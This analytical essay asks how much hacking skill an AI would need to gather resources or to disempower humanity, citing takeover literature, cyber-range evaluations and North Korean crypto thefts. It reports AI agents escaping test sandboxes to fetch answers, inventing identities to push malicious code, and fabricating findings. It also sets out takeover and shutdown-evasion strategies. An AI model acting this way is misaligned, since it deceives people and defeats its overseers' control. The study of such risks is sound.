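# How much hacking ability an AI would need to gather resources, and how much to disempower humanity

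## Two jobs that hacking does in accounts of AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take lasting control of the world from humans. Many accounts of how this might happen include hacking, or breaking into computer systems. An AI is software, so other computers are the part of the world it can reach most easily. The accounts differ on what the hacking has to achieve. In some, the AI hacks to get money and computers, then defeats humanity by other means, such as weapons, robots or human allies. In others, the AI has to use hacking to defeat everyone who could stop it.

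Two invented cases show how far apart these tasks are.

In the theft case, an AI system has copied itself onto servers its developer does not control. It breaks into a cryptocurrency exchange, a company that holds digital money for its customers, and takes 40 million dollars. The exchange notices within a day, and police recover a third of the money. The AI spends the rest renting computers to run more copies of itself.

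In the shutdown case, governments have discovered a hostile AI and want to shut it down. Engineers can cut the power to data centres, telecoms companies can disconnect cables, and armies can bomb buildings. The AI has no robots, weapons or human allies, so it must use hacking alone to leave all of these people unable to act.

The AI in the theft case is doing *resource hacking*, which means breaking into systems to gain money, computing power, data or access, while defeating people by some other means. The shutdown case requires *decisive hacking*, which means breaking into systems in a way that itself disables the people and institutions able to stop the attacker.

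Resource hacking and decisive hacking have different conditions for success. Resource hacking succeeds if the AI gets something useful and keeps enough of it. The AI can pick its victims, so it can fail to rob nine exchanges and still succeed by robbing a tenth. The victims may know exactly what happened, as long as they can't take everything back. In decisive hacking, the AI can't choose its targets, because it has to stop everyone who could switch it off. If it overlooks one army or one group of engineers, that group may be able to undo the rest. The effect also has to last until the AI no longer depends on anything that humans could destroy or disconnect.

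That last condition is demanding because humans have some drastic options. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an AI with so many backup copies that removing them all would require shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. An AI could reach that position through resource hacking alone. It would then be very hard to get rid of, but it would not yet have defeated anyone. People desperate enough could still try either measure, and in the shutdown case the AI must prevent them from succeeding.

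Some break-ins are hard to classify. Suppose an AI hijacks an army's drones. This is decisive hacking if losing the drones leaves the army unable to fight. But if the AI still has to use the drones to win a war, hacking has supplied the weapons and the AI defeats the army by force. Getting into the drones may take the same skill in both cases, so you can't tell how hard a job is from its label alone.

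### What a hack consists of

A hack usually starts with a flaw. *Schneider on Security*, a computer security text, calls unintended aspects of a system's design, implementation or configuration "vulnerabilities". For example, a programmer may forget to check what users type into a form, or an administrator may leave a default password in place.

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw in software to do what the software's owner did not permit. Writing an exploit is separate work from finding the flaw, and a flaw may turn out to be useless to an attacker. A working exploit may give the attacker a *foothold*, which is continuing unauthorised access to a system. The foothold is often on an unimportant machine, such as one employee's computer, so the attacker has to gain wider access and move through the network to a machine that matters. Once there, it can take money from an account,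 leak files or stop a system from working.

People who talk about hacking ability often have the early steps in mind, but the two jobs differ most in the last steps. Theft ends with a change to some records, so an AI that controls the right account has nearly finished. To cause a shutdown, the AI has to affect the physical world and what people can do there, which means getting into different kinds of machines.

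Many of those machines are *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as power stations, pumps and factories. In a RAND scenario, an AI controls robots, drones and the control systems of critical infrastructure. Breaking into a power company's email does not give an attacker access to the computers that run its turbines. The attacker may have to get into a separate network, and then has to understand the equipment well enough to make it do something specific.

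Some operators also use an *air gap*, the physical separation of a network from the internet and from other networks. An attacker can't connect to an air-gapped network from far away, but can still attack it through the files and devices that people carry in and out. An AI that can run a million copies of itself in data centres therefore gains less from those copies if it still needs a person to carry in a memory stick.

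Scale helps an attacker more where systems resemble each other. *Schneider on Security* explains that an attack that compromises one copy of a system will probably work on the other copies too, so keeping several identical copies protects against breakdowns but adds little protection against attackers. One exploit for a widely used program can give access to many organisations at once. This helps an attacker in either job, but it helps a thief more, because a thief can choose targets where the exploit works, while an attacker in the shutdown case must also deal with the organisations that run something else.

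### What counts as disempowerment

*Disempowerment* here means that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. Carlsmith uses the word in much the same way, for a permanent loss of power by more or less all humans. It could result from the actions of many AIs rather than one. He compares humans' possible position to that of chimpanzees, which have no say over the world even though no single human or institution runs it.

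Disempowerment includes extinction, but also outcomes that people survive. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* takes "defeat" to mean that humans could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and people would survive the last two. The wider literature on existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term prospects, also includes outcomes with survivors. Bales (2025) cites two examples from the philosopher Toby Ord, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

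Mass harm is distinct from disempowerment, and Carlsmith's six-premise argument for existential risk gives each its own premise. The fourth premise is that some AI systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, for example, more than a trillion dollars' worth. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity. A reader can accept the fourth and reject the fifth, and Carlsmith thinks humans might well contain and correct even quite harmful failures.

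*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI agents built to plan and carry out cyber operations on their own are a credible path to catastrophe. Its proposed remedies include more resilient infrastructure and "analogue redundancy", meaning backup equipment that works without computers. If the argument is right, governments have ample reason to worry, but such an attack wouldn't necessarily end human control. A country with no electricity and many dead may still have a government, an army, and people determined to find the cause.

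A temporary crisis doesn't count as disempowerment in this sense, because disempowerment is permanent. If hackers stop a government from functioning for three weeks, they haven't disempowered anyone unless something happens in those weeks that the government can't later reverse.

Carlsmith points out, however, that an AI seeking power would work against the people repairing the damage, unlike an ordinary disaster. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. Societies may therefore recover more slowly from an attacker who keeps attacking than they have from storms and equipment failures. How much more slowly depends on whether the attacker can get back in after people have noticed it, which again depends on its hacking ability.

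### Ruling the world and wrecking it

Two terms help distinguish these outcomes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other respects that is large enough for an AI "to achieve complete world domination". The researcher Kaj Sotala thought this threshold was too high for some purposes. His *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* added the *major strategic advantage*, which needs only to be "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", meaning one that could seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more.

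Sotala uses the second term because an AI can cause a catastrophe without being able to rule. For example, an AI's attack might destroy both civilisation and the AI itself. That AI would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it never dominated anything.

Sotala argues that an AI might attempt a takeover before it is sure of winning if other AI systems are preparing their own. Waiting would give a rival more time to move first, so the AI could sensibly act even on a poor chance of success. In one of his example scenarios, several such systems do catastrophic damage before humans contain them. He also warns that such a catastrophe could leave institutions too disordered to handle the next dangerous AI, so a failed takeover might still help a later one succeed.

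An AI that could black out a continent by hacking might have a major strategic advantage. It would have to succeed in the shutdown case to gain a decisive strategic advantage through hacking alone. Hacking for resources doesn't provide either advantage by itself, but it can pay for things that do.

### Bostrom's hacking superpower

Much later writing on the subject draws on a list in Bostrom's book of six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, names them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, the uses of hacking include stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control. A blogger's account of the same chapter, *Superintelligence*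 (2020), also mentions hijacking military robots and equipment.

One entry on the list covers both jobs, because taking money and hardware belongs with the theft case, while taking an army's robots may belong with the shutdown case.

In Bostrom's main takeover story, the AI prepares in secret before striking openly, and hacking mostly gathers the resources it needs to strike. *Nick Bostrom* (2018), an encyclopedia-style profile, describes a secret phase in which the AI pays people online who don't know what they are working for and hacks computer systems, including automated laboratories. Bostrom also considers hacked nuclear missile launches as a way of causing disorder, but he thinks a sudden decisive strike is more likely and more effective.

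Criminals rob companies without being better at hacking than everybody else put together, so an AI could too. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A reader who applies that standard to all hacking will set the bar for theft far too high, and will think an AI that hacks about as well as a good criminal gang is harmless, when it may not be.

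The opposite mistake is to conclude that an AI able to steal money could also disable its opponents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that North Korea has taken billions through intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that an escaped AI could copy and improve on these methods. The comparison is reasonable for resource hacking, but it would be a poor argument for the larger claim, since North Korea's thefts have not left its own enemies unable to fight. The paper does not argue otherwise, and it describes robots as a more direct route to power for the AI, with physical machines doing what the stolen money could not do alone.

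Hacking does both jobs in Karnofsky's essay. His AIs need servers and property that humans can't shut down, and one way to get them is through security holes at the companies running the AIs. His impression is that such holes are widespread and that "reasonably competent people" can find many of them. Taking control of human weapons requires more. He writes that this is potentially possible if the AIs greatly outnumber the humans who work on cybersecurity and can also coordinate with the AIs that are supposed to be helping those humans. Karnofsky also treats disabling most of the world's equipment as one option among several. His AIs might instead build a large army or develop extremely powerful weapons, in which case they would rely much less on hacking.

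Military analysts have imagined hacking between states that comes closer to being decisive. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony by a RAND researcher to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) raises the prospect of a "splendid first cyber strike" so effective that the victim cannot strike back in kind. Such a strike would prevent only a cyber counterattack, and the victim may still be able to retaliate with missiles. Mitre lists an AI that escapes human control as a separate problem, and nothing in his testimony implies that such an AI would have a weapon of this sort.

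There is also little precedent for disabling an army by hacking. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have almost always been tactical in practice and have rarely had the broad, sustained effects that theorists expected. He thinks AI will change this considerably, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. If he is right, future attackers could do more than the historical record suggests. But the shortage of experts is only part of why disabling an army is harder than robbing an exchange, and more experts would not automatically remove the other obstacles.

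Sotala proposed asking what level of a given capability an AI would need to be dangerous, and cautioned that the answer depends on the defences of the time. For hacking, the question needs a separate answer for each job. How well defended a target must the AI be able to break into? At what scale and how reliably must it work, given that some attempts will fail and defenders will notice others? And if AI turns out to hack no better than skilled human teams, which accounts of takeover still work?

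## What counts as hacking capability, and how much AI systems have

Attackers differ both in how many targets they can break into and in how difficult a target they can break into, so a single measure of hacking ability can be misleading. For example, a thousand average burglars can rob a thousand houses in a night, which no master safe-cracker could do. But if none of the burglars can open a bank vault, sending all of them to the bank won't help. Whether the burglars or the safe-cracker are the bigger threat depends on whether the valuables are in the houses or in the vault.

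Hacking ability has at least six parts. *Skill* is how difficult a target the attacker can break into in a single operation. *Number* is how many operations it can run at once, and *speed* is how quickly it finishes each one. *Reliability* is how often an operation of a given difficulty succeeds. *Patience* is the ability to keep an operation going for months without losing track of it or getting caught. *Access* is having things the attacker may not be able to get through a computer alone, such as a rare turbine controller to practise on or an employee willing to carry a memory stick into the building.

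Some of these can stand in for others. If an exploit works on one company in fifty, an attacker who tries it on five hundred will probably get into several, so number makes up for poor reliability. An attacker who finishes a job in an hour can do as much in a day as 24 attackers who each need a day. Skill can sometimes replace access, since a good enough exploit may remove the need for an insider.

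Adding more attackers usually doesn't make up for a lack of skill. Adding copies of an AI model may help even less than adding people, because the copies tend to know and overlook the same things. The search for software flaws is an important exception. A large program has millions of lines of code, and a thousand copies can each read a different part of it. Only one copy has to find a flaw, and then all of them can use it. When work can be divided like this, an attacker can pay for more copies and get results close to those of a more skilled attacker.

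Failed attempts can also alert a target's defenders, and many attempts on the same target will provoke a response. An AI hacking to gather resources can stick to weakly defended targets and move on when an attempt fails. Hacking to disempower humanity would also require breaking into heavily defended targets, and the AI would probably get few tries at each one.

### A ladder of attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, ranks attackers by the resources they can put into one operation. The report is about the theft of AI models, but the ranking is useful for hacking in general.

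| Level | Typical attacker | Most it can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | 1 person for several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy opportunities | 1 person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate, such as a large ransomware gang | 10 people, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, $1 billion |

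The *human-team limit* is the assumption that AI does each hacking operation about as well as a skilled criminal or state team, though it may run many operations at once. On RAND's ladder, this means level 3 or 4 for each operation. Human teams also carry out level 5 operations, but a billion dollars can buy a lot besides hacking skill, including spies and replicas of the target's equipment. So a million copies of an AI with level 4 skill would not automatically be a level 5 attacker.

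Some researchers use the term *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent*, or HACCA, for an AI that could work at level 3 or above with no human supervision. By their definition, a HACCA must be able to attack well-defended networks in many stages over weeks or years, while avoiding detection and keeping its access. It must also be able to run its own organisation, which includes setting up computers, paying for them, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown. At a minimum, it must be able to carry out an operation that would take ten experienced hackers several months and cost up to a million dollars.

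A model could therefore be an excellent hacker without being a HACCA, because it might still be bad at running an operation. Most published tests measure technical hacking skill.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. A model has to plan the whole attack itself and recover when something goes wrong. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

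*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tracked how AI agents improved at long attacks. According to figures that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it over eighteen months. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model had completed the whole attack, and the models did much worse when they had to manage several processes at once.

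That changed in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts. The Cooling Tower result is more relevant to decisive hacking because it involves operational technology. However, success on a simulator doesn't mean that a model could control an unfamiliar plant.

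AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find, as it had in the earlier ranges. A security company helped build the range, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The models' only task was to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, without human help.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved this cyber range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra eleven, after an unrelated technical fault cut one short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network,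 tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

These are remarkable results, but the conditions of the test matter.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so a member of the public might not be able to do the same with the released product. This matters less here because the aim is to find out what a model can do, including if its safeguards fail.

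Zero Energy also had automated security software but no people watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or caused damage on a live network. A human security team that noticed an intruder in the fifth hour could have disconnected it before the fifteenth.

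Finally, AISI misconfigured the network, so the models could reach internal systems without having to break in first. They still had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold. The test therefore shows much more about what the models can do from a foothold than about how they would get one.

Other differences from real life are harder to weigh. Zorz notes that AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 says a small network offers fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. More money, better supporting software or a human partner might have improved the results, and AISI describes the results as the minimum the models can do.

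The perfect record is good evidence that the models can beat Zero Energy nearly every time. But all 23 successes were against that one network, so they don't show that the models can beat nearly every network of similar difficulty.

Stealth is a bigger gap. AISI said its earlier ranges had no active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alerts, so a noisy attack could score as well as a quiet one. The security testing company Irregular measured evasion separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded in all of Irregular's network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in all of its tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Evasion scores barely changed, at 52% for the new model and 51% for the older one.

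Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, but the two results probably don't conflict. The testers are likely using the word for different levels of defence, and there are likely targets better defended than Zero Energy that the model could not beat.

### Break-ins to real systems

We can learn some things from real incidents that we can't learn from simulations, but the incidents are harder to generalize from because nobody chose the targets to be a fair sample.

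In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first large case, an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group got Anthropic's coding model to take part by presenting the attacks as defensive security tests. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and humans stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

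That campaign stood out for the number and speed of its operations more than for skill. Its tools were mostly ordinary and freely available, but a few people could direct so many operations at once, which was new. A spy agency or a thief can tolerate a low success rate across thirty targets. The invented results would be a more serious problem for an AI working alone, because it might act on a success that never happened.

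In 2026 several models broke into real systems during security tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI models escaped an environment the company thought was isolated and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the models worked for a weekend, using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws, to get the answers to their test problem. Breaking into a real company this way takes considerable skill.

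In other cases the models had internet access from the start. Irregular, which was running tests for Anthropic and OpenAI, had connected models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations, and an OpenAI model used a basic flaw and credentials it had found to operate a real website. Google and Meta models also reached real systems over the summer. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of these break-ins used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The break-ins are better evidence of weak security in many real systems than of exceptional skill in the models.

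AISI had its own incident on 28 July, during a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In one, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. According to DataCentreNews UK, the maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

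Of these cases, this one comes closest to recruiting an insider. The agent understood that it had to get past a person to reach the system, and its plan for doing so was plausible but failed. We can't tell from one failure how often such plans would work.

Transformer notes that the unwanted behaviour in each of these incidents went undetected for at least several days, and sometimes for weeks or months. This is weak evidence that the models are good at hiding, because the testers' monitoring was plainly poor. A bank or an army that expected an attack would presumably monitor its systems more closely.

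Criminals and spies are now using AI agents as well. In September the NCSC had not seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes that companies were issuing. By late November it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but exploited no new weaknesses, so attackers seem so far to be using AI mainly to attack more targets.

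### When an AI could run a whole campaign

The researchers who defined HACCAs also estimated that these systems might become possible between 2028 and 2030. They used the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. They took a month of human work, about 192 hours, as a rough standard for a HACCA and extended two existing trends until they reached that length.

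The first trend came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In December 2025, the best model had a time horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes on software tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Reaching 192 hours would take 4.9 doublings, which on this trend would happen in late 2028. The second trend came from AISI's cyber tasks, where the horizon was 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025 and was doubling every eight months. Reaching 192 hours on this trend would take 7.2 doublings, until the second quarter of 2030.

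Results since then suggest that progress has been faster than the cyber trend. The trend implies a horizon of about four hours in July 2026 and 20 hours only in early 2028. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that by July 2026 the strongest models were completing The Last Ones, which takes 20 hours of human work, six or seven times in ten. If we start again from 20 hours in July 2026 and keep the same eight-month doubling time, the month-long horizon arrives in autumn 2028 instead of 2030.

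This correction is rough because a time horizon is supposed to summarise many tasks, and The Last Ones is a single, weakly defended network. Zero Energy is harder, but we can't place it on the same curve without an estimate of how long it would take people. Some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one.

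A second difficulty is that the horizon assumes success only half the time. At 80% reliability, the software horizon of the December 2025 model was 55 minutes, down from more than six hours. The chance of failure matters little to an attacker who can try again for a few hundred dollars, but it matters a lot when the first failure alerts the target.

A HACCA needs all of its abilities at once, so it can't arrive before the slowest of them to develop. The forecast makes this point too, and lists long-term secrecy and coordination between agents among the things that the tests didn't cover. Irregular's flat evasion score suggests that this concern was reasonable. AI systems are well ahead of the forecast on the attacking half of the definition, but it is hard to put any date on when they might meet the half that concerns survival.

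### What OpenAI's "Critical" level measures

OpenAI uses a different threshold. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which abilities call for stronger safeguards, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
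- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, making it the first model with that rating. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. Thesis9 explains that AISI's later result mainly supports the second condition, since the models received only a goal and devised their own route through Zero Energy.

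Neither condition matches the needs of resource hacking or decisive hacking very well. For resource hacking, the Critical threshold is probably too high. A thief can avoid hardened targets, and criminals already make a living by exploiting old software and stolen passwords. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. Concern about an AI stealing money or computing power should therefore start below Critical.

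OpenAI's Critical threshold is too low for decisive hacking. Both of its conditions are about gaining access, and a model can meet them without keeping that access for a week or controlling a power station. The first condition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, whereas an AI in the shutdown case has to deal with all the opponents who could stop it. That AI would need Critical-level abilities, or a substitute for them, and a good deal more. OpenAI uses the threshold to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so a model that reaches it isn't necessarily able to disable a country.

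### Whether AI has passed the human-team limit

AI passed human teams some time ago in the number of attacks it can attempt, and the human-team limit allows for this. At $168 a run, the million dollars that RAND assigns to a level 3 operation would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's. RAND's ladder assumes that attackers with more money can do harder things because they can hire more and better people. The link between money and ability is now much weaker, because an amateur with $1,000 could pay for five runs of an attack that beat AISI's best simulated defences.

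Skill is closer to the human-team limit, and probably beyond it in finding software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski relay Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. Few human teams, if any, could do this across so many systems. A limit set at human-team level therefore probably somewhat understates AI's current ability to find flaws.

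How well AI systems can turn those flaws into working attacks is less certain. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included material about those flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and the score dropped to 39%. Although the model also found and used two unknown flaws in the process, a score of 39% looks more like the work of a strong human specialist than of something far more capable.

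For whole operations against defended organisations, the limit seems to describe the technical work reasonably well. A model that gets through Zero Energy is doing what a skilled team does once it has a foothold. It is unknown whether the model could do so while a competent security team was trying to remove it.

The assumption may overstate AI's patience. The human attackers in the SolarWinds espionage campaign reached their victims through a compromised software update and kept their operation going for roughly 9 to 15 months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than a day, and nobody was trying to catch it. The tests don't show whether a model could keep going for months. There is even less evidence about AI's access to rare equipment or insiders, apart from one agent's failed attempt to use false identities to win over a volunteer.

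So an argument that relies on the human-team limit assumes that AI has some abilities it has yet to demonstrate and lacks some it already has. The abilities it leaves out could matter a great deal for theft, because a thief can use a large supply of new flaws wherever they work. An attacker trying to disable an army would also benefit from the flaws, but would depend far more on stealth and endurance, which the limit assumes AI has.

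## What North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts show about stealing money

North Korea's hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and the government is believed to have spent much of it on weapons. Here a hostile actor uses hacking to gather resources, while the threat comes from its missiles. The thefts are unusually well documented because blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, let outsiders trace stolen coins through some of their later transfers.

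If human teams can fund a hostile state by stealing cryptocurrency, an AI that hacks about as well as they do might be able to fund itself the same way. That depends on how the thefts worked, how much of the stolen money the thieves kept, and how closely an AI's situation resembles North Korea's.

### The Binance theft

In the largest theft, on 29 October 2026, hackers emptied wallets belonging to Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. According to *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026), Binance first suspected that the hackers had got in through one software engineer's laptop. On 3 November, the company said in a fuller account that the attack had begun in June and involved several employees.

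According to *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026), an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems mistakenly installed malicious software in June while looking for an AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. But the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

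In September, they approached a different engineer through a real job-hunting site. Someone posing as a project director arranged two rounds of interviews, the second with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist. The engineer then downloaded a test assignment onto his work computer, and Binance's security software failed to detect the malware in it. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more engineers, including the one they had targeted in June. Nine days later, they reached the service that approves payments from Binance's wallets.

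The first transfers in the Binance theft took almost $400 million, according to *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). While Binance was investigating them, the attackers took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin. About 50 further transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Binance said it lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke the attackers' access.

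*North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, puts the Binance theft at $6.36 billion and says that most of it left in about 20 minutes. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals went on for nearly four hours. Both can be true if the attackers took the largest sums first. The totals differ slightly, partly because the price of the coins changed. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that the same coins were worth $6.36 billion when they moved and $6.23 billion when TRM reported the theft.

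The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea two days later and named a group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denied it and called the accusation "absurd". Three companies that trace cryptocurrency had already reached the FBI's conclusion. White (2026) explains in *It's always North Korea* that the country's hackers prepare their wallets and move the money afterwards in recognisable ways, and sometimes reuse wallets from earlier thefts.

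The theft did not put Binance out of business. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the company held enough of the same currencies in reserve to cover 90% of the losses, and promised to repay its customers in full. It began restoring withdrawals on 1 November. The largest hacking theft on record closed Binance for a few days, which suggests that robbing an organisation falls well short of disabling it.

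### What the thieves kept

Much of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and keeps at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer can block any wallet that holds its tokens, as a bank can freeze an account. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues one such token, froze $971 million in tokens 37 minutes after the main transfers. Another issuer, Circle, froze $823 million three minutes later. Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer that could freeze them.

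By 30 October, companies and other organisations had frozen nearly $2.7 billion, according to TRM Labs, and the attackers still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. That leaves about $1.3 billion of the theft unaccounted for. Later freezes explain some of the gap, since the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion by 23 November, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release of that date, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Some of the remaining $1 billion or so had probably already gone to launderers.

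Freezing money is much quicker than returning it. In November, American prosecutors obtained court orders covering more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, and then asked a court to confiscate $1.1 billion. Binance got its first stolen money back on 2 December, about $28 million, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). That was less than half a percent of what the hackers took.

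Whether stolen money is frozen or returned matters far more to the victim than to the thief, who can't spend it in either case. White points out that some of the coins may end up where neither side can reach them, so Binance may lose more than North Korea gains.

Subtracting the $2.9 billion from the total leaves at most about $3.5 billion that the thieves could have kept. They will have received less than that, because turning stolen cryptocurrency into usable money costs money. The launderers break it into many small amounts, move it repeatedly to make it harder to follow, and exchange it through businesses that ask few questions. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the tracing company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through about 12,000 wallets in the first few days.

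Chinese criminal networks, rather than North Koreans, may have run most of those transactions. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has followed these groups for years, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands its takings to such networks in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The networks then bear the risk that somebody will freeze the money. They presumably charge a lot for this, but even if they kept half of the $3.5 billion, North Korea would have made more than $1.7 billion.

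### Other thefts

The Binance attack resembled one on Bybit, another exchange, which lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for this theft too. Fortune (2026) reports that the attackers got into the laptop of a software developer at an outside company whose platform Bybit used, then stole the developer's credentials.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve a payment. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the attackers altered what the approvers saw on their screens, so that the approvers themselves authorised the theft. Within a month, the thieves had converted 86% of the stolen ether into bitcoin.

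In both cases, the attackers got in through an employee's computer and then misused a system for approving payments. Other North Korean thefts also began with deception. Before taking about $290 million from the trading platform Drift in 2026, attackers posed as a trading firm and shared software with people who worked on the platform, according to The Record. In a scheme that the FBI calls FaceStealer, hackers invite people to fake video meetings and play recordings of earlier victims to make the meeting look full. They then use each new victim's accounts to approach that person's contacts. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that the scheme brought in more than $400 million in 18 months.

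The thefts take a lot of technical skill and at least as much skill in deceiving people. Very few involved beating the strongest part of the target's security.

### How much North Korea has stolen

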